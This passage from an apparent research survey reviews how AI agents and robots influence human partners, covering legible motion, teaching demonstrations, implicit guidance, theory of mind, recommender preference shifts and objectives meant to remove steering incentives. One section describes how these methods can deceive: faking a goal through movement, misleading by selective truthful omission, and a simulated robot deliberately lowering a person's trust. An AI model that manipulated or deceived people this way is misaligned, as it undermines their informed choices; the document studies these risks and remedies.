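For example, two jars might sit 4 units in front of the hand, one 1 unit to the right and the other 1 unit to the left, with path length as the cost. If the hand goes straight for the right-hand jar, an observer who was undecided at first is 60% sure of that jar after 2 units of movement. If the hand sets off at 45 degrees to the right instead, the observer is 71% sure after the same distance, but the whole path is 4.62 units long instead of 4.12. Dragan and Srinivasa say they never programmed exaggeration into the robot, though they point out that animators use it for the same purpose.

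To test this, they recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some of them had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers earned more points the earlier they came, and wrong answers earned none. Participants averaged 6.75 points for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable movements was statistically significant, but the effect was small.

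One reason may be that people disagree about what counts as an efficient movement. For the two-armed robot, viewers didn't find the supposedly predictable reach any more expected than the legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought the robot would move, and got five different answers. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would avoid the second object by a wide margin because its hand was so big.

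Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. The score can keep rising as the path gets stranger, because the model includes only the goals on its list. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be, and they tested seven limits with about 300 people. As the limit was loosened, legibility rose and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident about the goal when the exaggeration was extreme than when it was moderate, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

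Those viewers were only watching, but *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports on a physical task that people and a robot did together. Predictable and legible motion improved performance as well as ratings of trust and comfort. The robot in such a task influences people, since someone who knows which jar it is reaching for can take the other one, but they are free to do something else with that knowledge.

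### Demonstrations that teach

An agent can also use its actions to teach a partner about the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied how people do this. Someone who is just doing a task picks an efficient sequence of actions, whereas a teacher should pick a sequence that leads the learner to the right conclusion about what is rewarding. They model the teacher's choice as

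$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

where $j$ is a sequence of actions, $R$ is the true reward, and $P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)$ is the probability that a learner doing inverse planning would assign to $R$ after watching $j$. The exponent $\alpha$ (unrelated to adaptability) sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration. If one route would leave the learner 80% sure of the right answer and the only other route 50% sure, a teacher with $\alpha = 1$ picks the clearer route 62% of the time. With $\alpha = 4$, the teacher picks it 87% of the time.

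In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. About half only had to reach the goal, and the rest had to show a partner where it was. A person could reach a goal in the upper right by going right first or up first. Going right first also fits a goal in the lower right, so going up first is clearer. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner the goal took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

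The second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which lost points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching detoured over safe coloured tiles when plain white ones would have done. Some teachers also walked back and forth between two safe colours. Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to standard software for inferring rewards, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The software learned more from the people who were teaching.

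The teachers in these experiments were people, so the results support the formula as a description of how people teach, but they don't show that people would learn as well from a robot that used it. In the kitchen, an agent might make a detour on its way to the pot to carry a tomato slowly past a partner who thinks there are none left. The partner would at least have to notice the tomato, if not realise that the detour was for their benefit.

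### Guiding people toward a better plan

Sometimes the partner can see all the relevant facts but can't work out the best plan. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, built a game that poses this problem. A person and an agent chase two targets through a maze and must trap one from both sides. Neither player can turn back, so they need to agree early on which target to chase. One target may look closer but have an escape route, and only the agent knows exactly how the targets will move.

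The researchers compared three agents, which differ in what they assume about the person's choice of target:

- The supportive agent assumes that the person won't change their mind. It infers which target they want and helps them catch it.
- The explicit agent tells the person which target is best and assumes that they will go after it.
- The implicit agent assumes that the person will infer its target from its movements and may switch to that target.

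The implicit agent predicts the person's next target $\theta'$ from its own action $a_A$ and the positions $o$ in the maze:

$$P(\theta' \mid o, a_A) \;\propto\; P(\theta')\, P(a_A \mid o, \theta')$$

The agent's shortest path runs through the middle of the maze and is the same for both targets, so taking it doesn't reveal which target the agent is chasing. If a detour is nine times as likely for an agent chasing the upper target as for one chasing the lower, the model predicts that an undecided person will choose the upper target 90% of the time. Each step loses a point and catching the person's target earns 100, so a detour loses little relative to the reward. The agent also updates its belief about the person's target after each of the person's moves, so its influence is conditional on those moves.

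Nakahashi and Yamada tested the agents with 100 people online and excluded three who failed a simple check. People caught the best target significantly more often with implicit or explicit guidance than with the supportive agent. The implicit and explicit agents didn't differ significantly, even though nobody had told the participants to treat the implicit agent's movements as advice. People rated their feeling of having the initiative higher with the implicit agent than with the explicit one.

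This is good evidence that movement can improve people's plans without making them feel controlled. But felt autonomy was measured with only one survey question, and the explicit agent's display contained extra information that may have been distracting. Feeling in charge is also different from making an informed choice. Participants couldn't check either agent's advice, because they didn't know how the targets would flee, and they ended up at the best target about as often with either agent. A person who sees a target marked as the best at least knows that they are getting advice, while a person guided by the implicit agent may not realise it. People rated the targets of all three agents about equally easy to identify, and Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that they may not have recognised the guidance as the agent's intention.

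The implicit agent's model also assumes that a person who works out the agent's target adopts it, so it cannot represent someone who understands the target but disagrees with it. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest adding a measure of individual adaptability like the one Nikolaidis and colleagues used.

### Correcting what a partner thinks the agent knows

People can only help an agent well if they know what it has and hasn't understood. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studied this using a task in which a person teaches a program to sort cards that vary in colour, shape, number and fill. The person knows the rule, which might be that red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. After the person places each card, the program makes a statement about what it has learned. The person ends the session once they think the program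 knows the rule.

Teachers tend to place cards that resemble the rule. With the example rule, they keep sorting red and blue cards, although they may still need other cards to rule out that the bins depend on shape. They may also expect the program's replies to be about colour, and so overlook signs that it is still considering something else. Callaghan and colleagues therefore gave the program second-order theory of mind, which let it reason about what the teacher believes the program knows. It considers several models of the teacher, some with these biases and some without, and raises the probability of those that predicted the cards the teacher has placed. It uses these models only to track beliefs, not to plan, which avoids the step that takes the most computation.

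Let $\phi$ be a possible part of the rule, such as "the rule is about colour". In slightly simplified notation, the program scores the value of correcting the teacher about $\phi$ as

$$R(\phi) = b(\phi) \sum_{m} b(m)\, b_m(\phi)\, \big|\, b(\phi) - b_m(\phi)\, \big|$$

Here $b(\phi)$ is the probability the program assigns to $\phi$, $b(m)$ is the probability it assigns to teacher model $m$, and $b_m(\phi)$ is the probability that a teacher described by $m$ would think the program assigns to $\phi$. Suppose the program assigns 40% to the rule being about colour. It also assigns 90% to a model in which the teacher thinks that figure is 95%, and 10% to a model in which the teacher correctly thinks it is 40%. The score is then about 0.19. The score is zero if the teacher's estimate is correct under every model.

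When the score passes a threshold, the program states what the teacher seems to want it to know, then names an alternative it hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, it states only how confident it is in some part of the rule.

Callaghan and colleagues tested this in person and analysed the results of 30 teachers, who each taught three programs. The two comparison programs had no model of the teacher's beliefs, but they could also make two statements of confidence at once. One did so whenever the second-order model would have made a correction, and the other did so at random times. The researchers measured how informative each card was compared with the best card the teacher could have placed. Teachers placed more informative cards after a correction than after two statements from either comparison program. The model's timing also helped. After single statements, which had the same form in all three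 programs, teachers placed more informative cards with the two programs that used this timing.

Teachers rated the second-order program's feedback as more useful, at an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. They weren't significantly more confident in it, and the sessions weren't significantly shorter. Many said the programs were hard to tell apart. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught this program better but "aren't necessarily aware it's happening". The program stated its information openly, so teachers could have weighed it and ignored it, even if they didn't notice its effect on their teaching.

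### Speech compared with movement

Speech doesn't always convey information better than demonstration. *Show or Tell?* compared the two in a cooperative teaching game between people. When teacher and learner perceived the game differently, teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. For example, a partner facing a robot could misunderstand which pot it means by "the left pot," but the robot would have trouble acting out "only if the soup is vegetarian."

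The effect of communication also depends on what the agent says. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Nikolaidis and colleagues let a robot choose between acting and speaking. It could ask the person to take a particular action or tell them about the information behind its decisions. Asking was the most effective way to communicate the robot's intent, and people still trusted the robot. When it didn't explain its actions well enough, many people doubted what it said about itself.

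A request with no reason worked better than an incomplete reason, which challenges the view that people should get reasons and then choose. A defender of that view can reply that people can refuse a spoken request more easily than they can resist a robot arm that keeps moving toward the other bottle. The result also suggests that a robot should give a full explanation or none, though a full one takes longer and may not be worth the time for a choice between two bottles.

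### Steering people to learn what they want

Information can also flow from the person to the robot. Ghose and colleagues use the term "critical decision points" for the revealing situations toward which their cooking robot steers people. At a state $s$ with action history $H$, the robot measures how much the possible goals disagree about the person's next action:

$$M(s, H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s, H),\; \bar{\pi}_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s, H)\big)$$

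$\bar{\pi}_{g}$ gives the probability of each action for someone with goal $g$, averaged over the ways of reaching that goal, and $D$ measures the difference between two such distributions. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew. Both need kale and several other ingredients, so the robot learns little from watching the person fetch them. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients itself. The person then has to put the kale in the bowl or in the pan, which shows the robot which dish they are making.

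To find such moves, the robot looks up to four actions ahead, alternating between its own actions and the person's likely responses. It prefers actions that fit many recipes, since these are unlikely to be wasted if its guess is wrong. It also prefers sequences of actions that would change its belief about the meal. Like Sadigh and colleagues' car, it replans after every action.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many extra steps the team needed.

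| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points without action history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

Bayesian Delegation represents passive inference here, since it doesn't create situations that would reveal the partner's intentions. Many recipes start the same way, so its early guesses were often wrong, and the robot acted on them. In a demonstration, a real robot poured tomato into a pan when the person was making a smoothie.

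The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the robot knew every possible recipe. Wu and colleagues designed Bayesian Delegation for cooks who act at the same time and can share a job, so Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to a task where the cooks take turns. In the real-robot test, one of the researchers cooked two meals with the robot.

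It is also doubtful that this counts as exchanging information. The person learns nothing from the robot and may not know that their next action is a test. They still choose the meal, but the robot influences when they reveal it. It uses up the actions that fit many recipes, leaving the person with those that reveal their goal. The person also couldn't wait, because the experiments required both cooks to act on every turn.

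The best defence is that the person wants the robot to know their goal. Someone making a salad benefits if the robot stops fetching things for a stew, and Ghose and colleagues point out that repeated questions can be a burden, especially for people who have difficulty speaking. But the method doesn't depend on that willingness. They also used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider had every reason to keep its destination secret. The seeker robot showed itself to make the hider flee toward a decision point, then moved out of sight so that the hider would go back to its original route and reveal where it was heading.

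A cooperative agent could come closer to an exchange by saying what it is trying to find out, or by asking directly when the question is easy to answer. Ghose and colleagues suggest combining their method with language. For example, a person might say that they want oatmeal, and the robot could then learn from their actions which toppings they like.

### The same methods can mislead

An agent that can predict what people will conclude from its actions can also mislead them. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the step from understanding observers to planning for them as "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". In the jar example, a robot that wants the left jar can set off at 45 degrees to the right and leave the observer 71% sure that it wants the wrong jar. The designer only has to put a false goal into the legibility score for the first part of the movement. Dragan's thesis includes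 deception as an extension of the method.

The teaching formula works the same way if the designer replaces the true reward with a false one. A program that tracks what its teacher believes about it could leave a mistaken belief uncorrected, or encourage it, when that was useful. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot misled a person for the good of the team by dropping bottles on purpose to lower the person's trust. A later section covers tests of whether language models can induce false beliefs.

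Supporters can answer that designers can rule out the clearest cases by requiring that the legibility score use the robot's actual goal and that an assistant state only what it believes to be true. These requirements are easier to specify than a general rule against bad influence. They don't protect people from an agent that is sincerely wrong, but a person can question a stated reason more easily than a detour in a maze.

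Such rules still allow an agent to mislead by choosing what to mention. Suppose there are tomatoes in the cupboard and fresh mushrooms in the fridge, and the person would like the mushrooms more. An agent that earns extra for tomato soup can truthfully point out the tomatoes and keep quiet about the mushrooms. The person makes their own choice, but from a list the agent has shortened in its own favour. Requiring the agent to be truthful doesn't remove its reason for doing this, because it still earns more when the person chooses tomatoes.

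## The view that an agent should have no incentive to steer

Supporters of a fourth view want designers to remove an agent's incentive to steer people, which remains even if the agent is required to be honest. If an agent's reward depends on what a person does or says, the agent can earn it by changing the person, and training will favour that method whenever it is the easiest. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a content recommender that does well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to them.

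A better model of the person makes this easier. In the tomato example, the agent loses 6 points by blocking and gains 20 if the partner switches. Suppose half of all partners want onions, and half of those would switch if blocked. An agent that can't tell partners apart would lose 1 point on average by blocking, so it doesn't block. An agent that can identify who wants onions blocks only those people and gains 4 points on average each time. If it can also identify which of them would switch, it blocks only those and gains 14 points each time.

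Designers could forbid blocking, but the agent would still gain from causing the switch in any other way, such as hiding the onions. Supporters of this view would rather change the objective so that the agent gains nothing from the switch.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A small one for the kitchen has two routes from the agent's action to its reward:

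$$\text{action} \to \text{person's state} \to \text{reward} \qquad\quad \text{action} \to \text{kitchen} \to \text{reward}$$

The person's state covers their desires, beliefs and habits. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over that state if changing it is a means of changing the reward. A diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the person's state to the reward.

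An agent's actions can affect its reward through a person even when the reward formula leaves the person out. The score in Overcooked counts only soups, but the soups depend on which ingredients the person goes for. An action that influences the person's choice can therefore change what happens in the kitchen, and so the score.

An agent can have an incentive without acting on it. It may never have tried blocking during training, or it may not be capable enough to work out that blocking would benefit it. A later section covers experiments in which trained models did act on such incentives. An agent can also change how people behave without having an incentive to, like the clumsy robot that people learn to walk around.

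### Giving no credit for changes in the person

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is to change what the agent gets credit for. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. In simplified notation, the ordinary and path-specific objectives are

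$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $U$ is the total reward, $Z_a$ is the delicate state that follows action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the one that would have followed the default action $\bar a$.

In the tomato kitchen, the default could be to let the person pass, and the delicate state could be the ingredient they are after. An agent that is sure its partner wants onions normally expects to gain 4 points by blocking. With the path-specific objective, it evaluates blocking as if the partner kept making onion soup, so it expects to lose 6 points. More accurate predictions of who would switch no longer give it a reason to block anyone.

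The paper gives the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a cook with this objective would make use of a partner's own decision to switch to tomatoes.

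Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but let the agent earn credit for this loyalty. Preferences drifted more slowly than with an ordinary agent, while accuracy and loyalty stayed about the same.

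These users still drifted because they moved toward anything they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove. For example, if the articles a person finds most interesting also radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise that person by showing them those articles, even if it has no incentive to do so.

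The method also requires a causal diagram of the situation, a way to observe the person's state, and an estimate of how that state would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, designers can't get this estimate from experiments without further assumptions, so they have to simulate the person or use a rough substitute, such as assuming that the person's state doesn't change.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

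Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, let the agent keep its credit but add a counterweight. They first train a model on people's past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender $\pi$. They then train the recommender to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t x_t \cdot \big(u_t^{\text{now}} + \nu_1\, u^{\text{start}} + \nu_2\, u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big)\right]$$

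The vector $x_t$ describes the item the person chose at step $t$, and its product with a set of preferences is the item's value by those preferences. The person's preferences at step $t$ are $u_t^{\text{now}}$, and their initial preferences are $u^{\text{start}}$. The preferences they would have developed by then with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender, are $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two baselines, $u^{\text{start}}$ and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, count.

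The table gives average totals for simulated users, with all three terms weighted equally.

| Preferences used to value the choices | Ordinary agent | Penalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalised agent was trained to raise the sum, so the improvement in the sum shows mainly that the training worked. The more useful result is that the agent lost about 30% of the value measured by current preferences. The loss could be quite different with real people, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that an agent would gain by shifting preferences.

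A penalty also discourages influence without removing the incentive for it. In a made-up example, one item is worth 3 points under all three sets of preferences, for a total of 9. Another is worth −2 under each of the two baselines but 10 to the person it has changed, for a total of 6, so the agent chooses the first. If the second item were worth 16 to the changed person, its total would be 12, and the agent would choose it instead.

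The baselines also penalize welcome changes. Someone who comes to love jazz through a recommender may not have loved it at the start, or after random recommendations. The method also depends on a model that predicts how each recommender would change a person, and an agent needs the same kind of model to steer people. A company that has the model could drop the last two terms and use it for steering.

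### Shortening the planning horizon

Influence often takes time to benefit the agent, so designers could have the agent plan only a few steps ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, to show when this works. A recommender can leave him alone, which he values at 10 points a step, or show him conspiracy content, which he rates at −100 the first time. That first exposure makes him a believer, and he rates any further conspiracy content at 100.

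Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0 points and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. The recommender therefore converts him only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can permanently switch from one set of preferences to another. If the person yields more reward per step in the long run after switching, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch.

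The air hockey results from Xie and colleagues fit this pattern, since only the blocker that planned across meetings learned to draw shots to the left.

But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short horizon can also rule out useful influence, since teaching someone a difficult concept may take more steps than the agent can plan ahead.

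### Helping without inferring a goal

Designers could instead reward the agent for increasing what the person can do, whatever they want to do with it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed this as a way to assist people without inferring their goals. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in Overcooked. Its objective is the person's "effective empowerment":

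$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I\big(a^H_t;\, s^{+} \mid s_t\big)\right]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the person's action $a^H_t$ reveals about a later state $s^{+}$. If someone is equally likely to go left or right and ends up in a different place each way, their action carries one bit of information about the future. If a crate forces them to the same place either way, their action carries none. An agent with this objective would move the crate without needing to know where the person is going.

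To estimate this, the agent learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's action. Its reward is how much that knowledge improves the prediction.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and the person's own reward. For a noisily rational person with rationality $\beta$ and average reward $\mathcal{J}$, and a long enough horizon,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}$$

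High empowerment therefore guarantees some reward. But the proof assumes that the person can reach every state, and it averages over goals spread evenly across those states, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular person will do well.

In Overcooked, they paired the agents with a program that imitated human players. The table gives the average rewards.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the reward | *AvE* | Acting at random |
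|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but two of the methods it was compared with were weak baselines that did no better than random in most kitchens. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. The agent was following its partner's lead, though filling the other pot might have finished a soup sooner.

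This objective doesn't favor any goal the agent could steer the person toward, but it can still give the agent a reason to change them. Mutual information can't exceed the unpredictability of the person's actions. If a cook always goes for onions, the score at that choice is zero, even when the path to the tomatoes is clear, so an agent could raise the score by making the cook less consistent. Myers and colleagues point to a related risk when a person's own goal limits their later options. For example, having a child leaves a couple less free to travel, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason.

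Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code. They took finished programs, cut each at a random point, and trained the assistant to reproduce the next stretch of text up to length

$$i^{*} = \max\big\{\, i : -\log \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far and $\hat\pi$ is a language model's estimate of how likely the continuation is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Its training data doesn't record whether anyone accepted a suggestion, so it gets no credit for persuading people. This comes closer to removing the incentive than the version for Overcooked does.

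Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. They preferred the trained one 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have just liked shorter ones. But in simulations with a language model as the programmer, it also beat assistants that Ellis and colleagues had trained to write continuations of a fixed length.

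Empowering one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped a user on a small grid while a bystander pursued a separate goal. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the user's goal, this happened in 49% to 96% of layouts. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander in place, the rate was 27% for those that maximised the user's empowerment and 96% for those that inferred the user's goal.

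Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the empowerment of both people. In layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but it reduced the user's reward. With an empowerment objective, designers don't have to choose which goal the agent should serve, but they still have to decide whose options count and by how much.

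### When the agent can change what the person wants

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues argues that the difficulty goes deeper than any one remedy. Standard training assumes a fixed reward function, but people change their minds, sometimes because of the agent. The paper therefore writes the person's reward as $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, where $\theta$ is their current cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$ along with the rest of the world:

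$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action can then be good by one version of the person's preferences and bad by another. In one of the paper's examples, a cook in Overcooked cares about the score but also enjoys some jobs more than others. They get a bonus of $\theta$ for each onion they deliver and $1-\theta$ for each plate. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion delivered moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

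A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who loves onions can collect a bonus of 3 per soup, while one who loves plates can collect only 1. An agent that maximises the cook's enjoyment, judged by their tastes at the time, has an incentive to block the plates until the cook gives up and carries onions. After three onions, the cook's preference parameter $\theta$ has risen from 0 to 0.875, and the cook now prefers onions. If the agent instead maximises reward according to the cook's original tastes, it has an incentive to keep them from trying onions in case they come to like them.

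Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence more broadly than Farquhar and colleagues do. In Carroll's definition, an objective has this incentive if every optimal policy for it changes how the person's reward function develops from how it would develop if the agent did nothing. Changes that are side effects also count. The paper then compares eight objectives that designers might use.

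| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Pays for making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections they had before they changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still cause harm |
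| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Rules out useful influence |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to pick the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

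The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another.

Path-specific objectives and preference-shift penalties are closest to the natural-shifts row. Carroll and colleagues show how the natural-shifts objective can fail with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Without the agent, he would keep wanting it and never try. An agent that judges outcomes by the preferences he would have had without it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates each step at −10. The objective doesn't penalize the agent for Derek's misery, even though it removes any reward for changing him.

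The two objectives that avoid unwanted influence, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous improvement, lead the agent to do nothing in most of the paper's examples. In one of these, Diana is slumped on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case can have the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet an agent whose objective uses only those numbers must treat them alike.

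This argument is more troubling for the view than the individual failures because it also applies to objectives that nobody has proposed yet. But it depends on a description that leaves out whatever makes the two cases seem different. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their preferences change. Diana might approve in advance of a trainer who talks her into exercising, while Bob would presumably not approve of becoming a conspiracy theorist. The examples are also invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

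### Blocking some paths but not others

The plate that Hong and colleagues' software cook put on the counter was useful only because the person responded to it. If designers treated everything the person does as delicate, the agent would have to evaluate putting down the plate as if the person would carry on with their onion regardless. The agent would lose time and gain nothing, so it would stop helping in this way. In the layout where neither player can finish a soup alone, it would have no reason to pass the person anything.

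Supporters can reply that designers need to block only some of the paths through the person. If designers treat only the person's tastes as delicate, the agent gets full credit for the plate, because someone with the same tastes would still pick it up. The agent gets no credit for making a cook fonder of onions.

But this choice also restores the agent's credit for blocking. A person who still prefers onions may make tomato soup if they can't reach the onions, so the agent again expects to gain 4 points by blocking them. Designers could add a measure of empowerment, since the plate gives the person an option and blocking takes one away. They would then have to decide how to weigh a lost option against a better soup.

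Beliefs are harder to separate, because the same arrow in the diagram represents both telling someone truthfully that there are tomatoes and telling them falsely that the onions have run out. Blocking that path would remove the incentive to lie, but it would also remove the incentive to tell a partner that the glass is in the cabinet, as Ying and colleagues' assistant does. If designers leave the path open, they need to require honesty separately, and even then the agent can gain by choosing which truths to mention.

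Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In their recommender test, they chose to protect preferences but not loyalty. A user who wanted to spend less time on the platform, or a company that profits from repeat visits, might have chosen differently.

Designers could let the person choose, but the person may disagree with their earlier self. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Even if the assistant's designers leave the decision to Alice, they still have to choose which of her two requests it should follow.

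## Whether steering helps the team and how long it lasts

An agent can model its partner without trying to change the partner's behavior. For example, a cook that sees its partner heading for the onions can fetch a plate instead. Steering helps only if the team does better than it would with an agent that just adapts in this way, so evidence that adaptive agents make good teammates doesn't show that steering helps. The four views disagree about whether the extra gain from steering is worth pursuing, so it matters how large that gain is and whether it lasts.

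### Teammates with and without theory of mind

In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020), 111 people played a cooking game modelled on Overcooked. 27 played with a planner that ignored its partner's intentions, 28 with one that inferred them, and the other 56 in pairs. Everyone cooked for 500 time steps in each of five kitchens. A soup earned 150 points if served immediately and lost a point for each step of delay.

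Both agents chose jobs by weighing how useful each job was against how far away it was. The agent with theory of mind also used its partner's last move to infer which job the partner was doing. If both were after the same job and the partner was closer, the agent with theory of mind left that job to the partner and chose another.

People scored about 122 points more per kitchen with this agent than with the one that ignored them (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). The benefit was largest in kitchens where the jobs were far apart and a duplicated trip wasted the most time. Pairs of people scored highest, even though they weren't allowed to talk or gesture.

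This is good evidence that an agent should pay attention to what its partner is doing. It doesn't show that the agent needs an elaborate model, because the other planner ignored its partner's intentions. Lim and colleagues note that their agent's behaviour amounts to a simple rule of leaving a job to whoever is closer. The agent also never tried to change what its partner did. A larger study, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), collected data from 119 people. Teams with its agent, which inferred a partner's latent strategy, scored significantly higher than teams with either of the two comparison agents.

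Results were less encouraging with a language model. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to build a teammate for a burger-making game. Every 75 time steps, an optional module read the game's history, described the person's habits and suggested how the agent should adjust. Each of the 68 people in the final analysis played three games with the module on and three with it off. The study also divided them into four groups by who could send messages. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

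| Who could send messages | With theory of mind | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 165.0 | 163.8 |
| Only the person | 168.5 | 175.6 |
| Only the agent | 169.7 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 180.8 | 177.2 |

The module made no significant difference to the score, but people felt the agent understood them better when the module was on, by about a third of a standard deviation. They judged this mostly from the agent's actions, such as whether it took on jobs that complemented theirs. Messages seemed to get in the way, and most people who could send them averaged fewer than one per game.

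One explanation is that people adapted to the weaker agent and made up the difference themselves. When Zhang and colleagues paired the agent with a rule-based program, which couldn't adapt, the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. But they ran only ten games with each version, and the difference, about 1.6 times its standard error, could be due to chance. The module may also have had little opportunity to help, since it updated its description of the person only about six times a game and pre-written rules handled much of the agent's play. A designer who relied on questionnaires would have concluded that the module improved teamwork more than the scores suggest.

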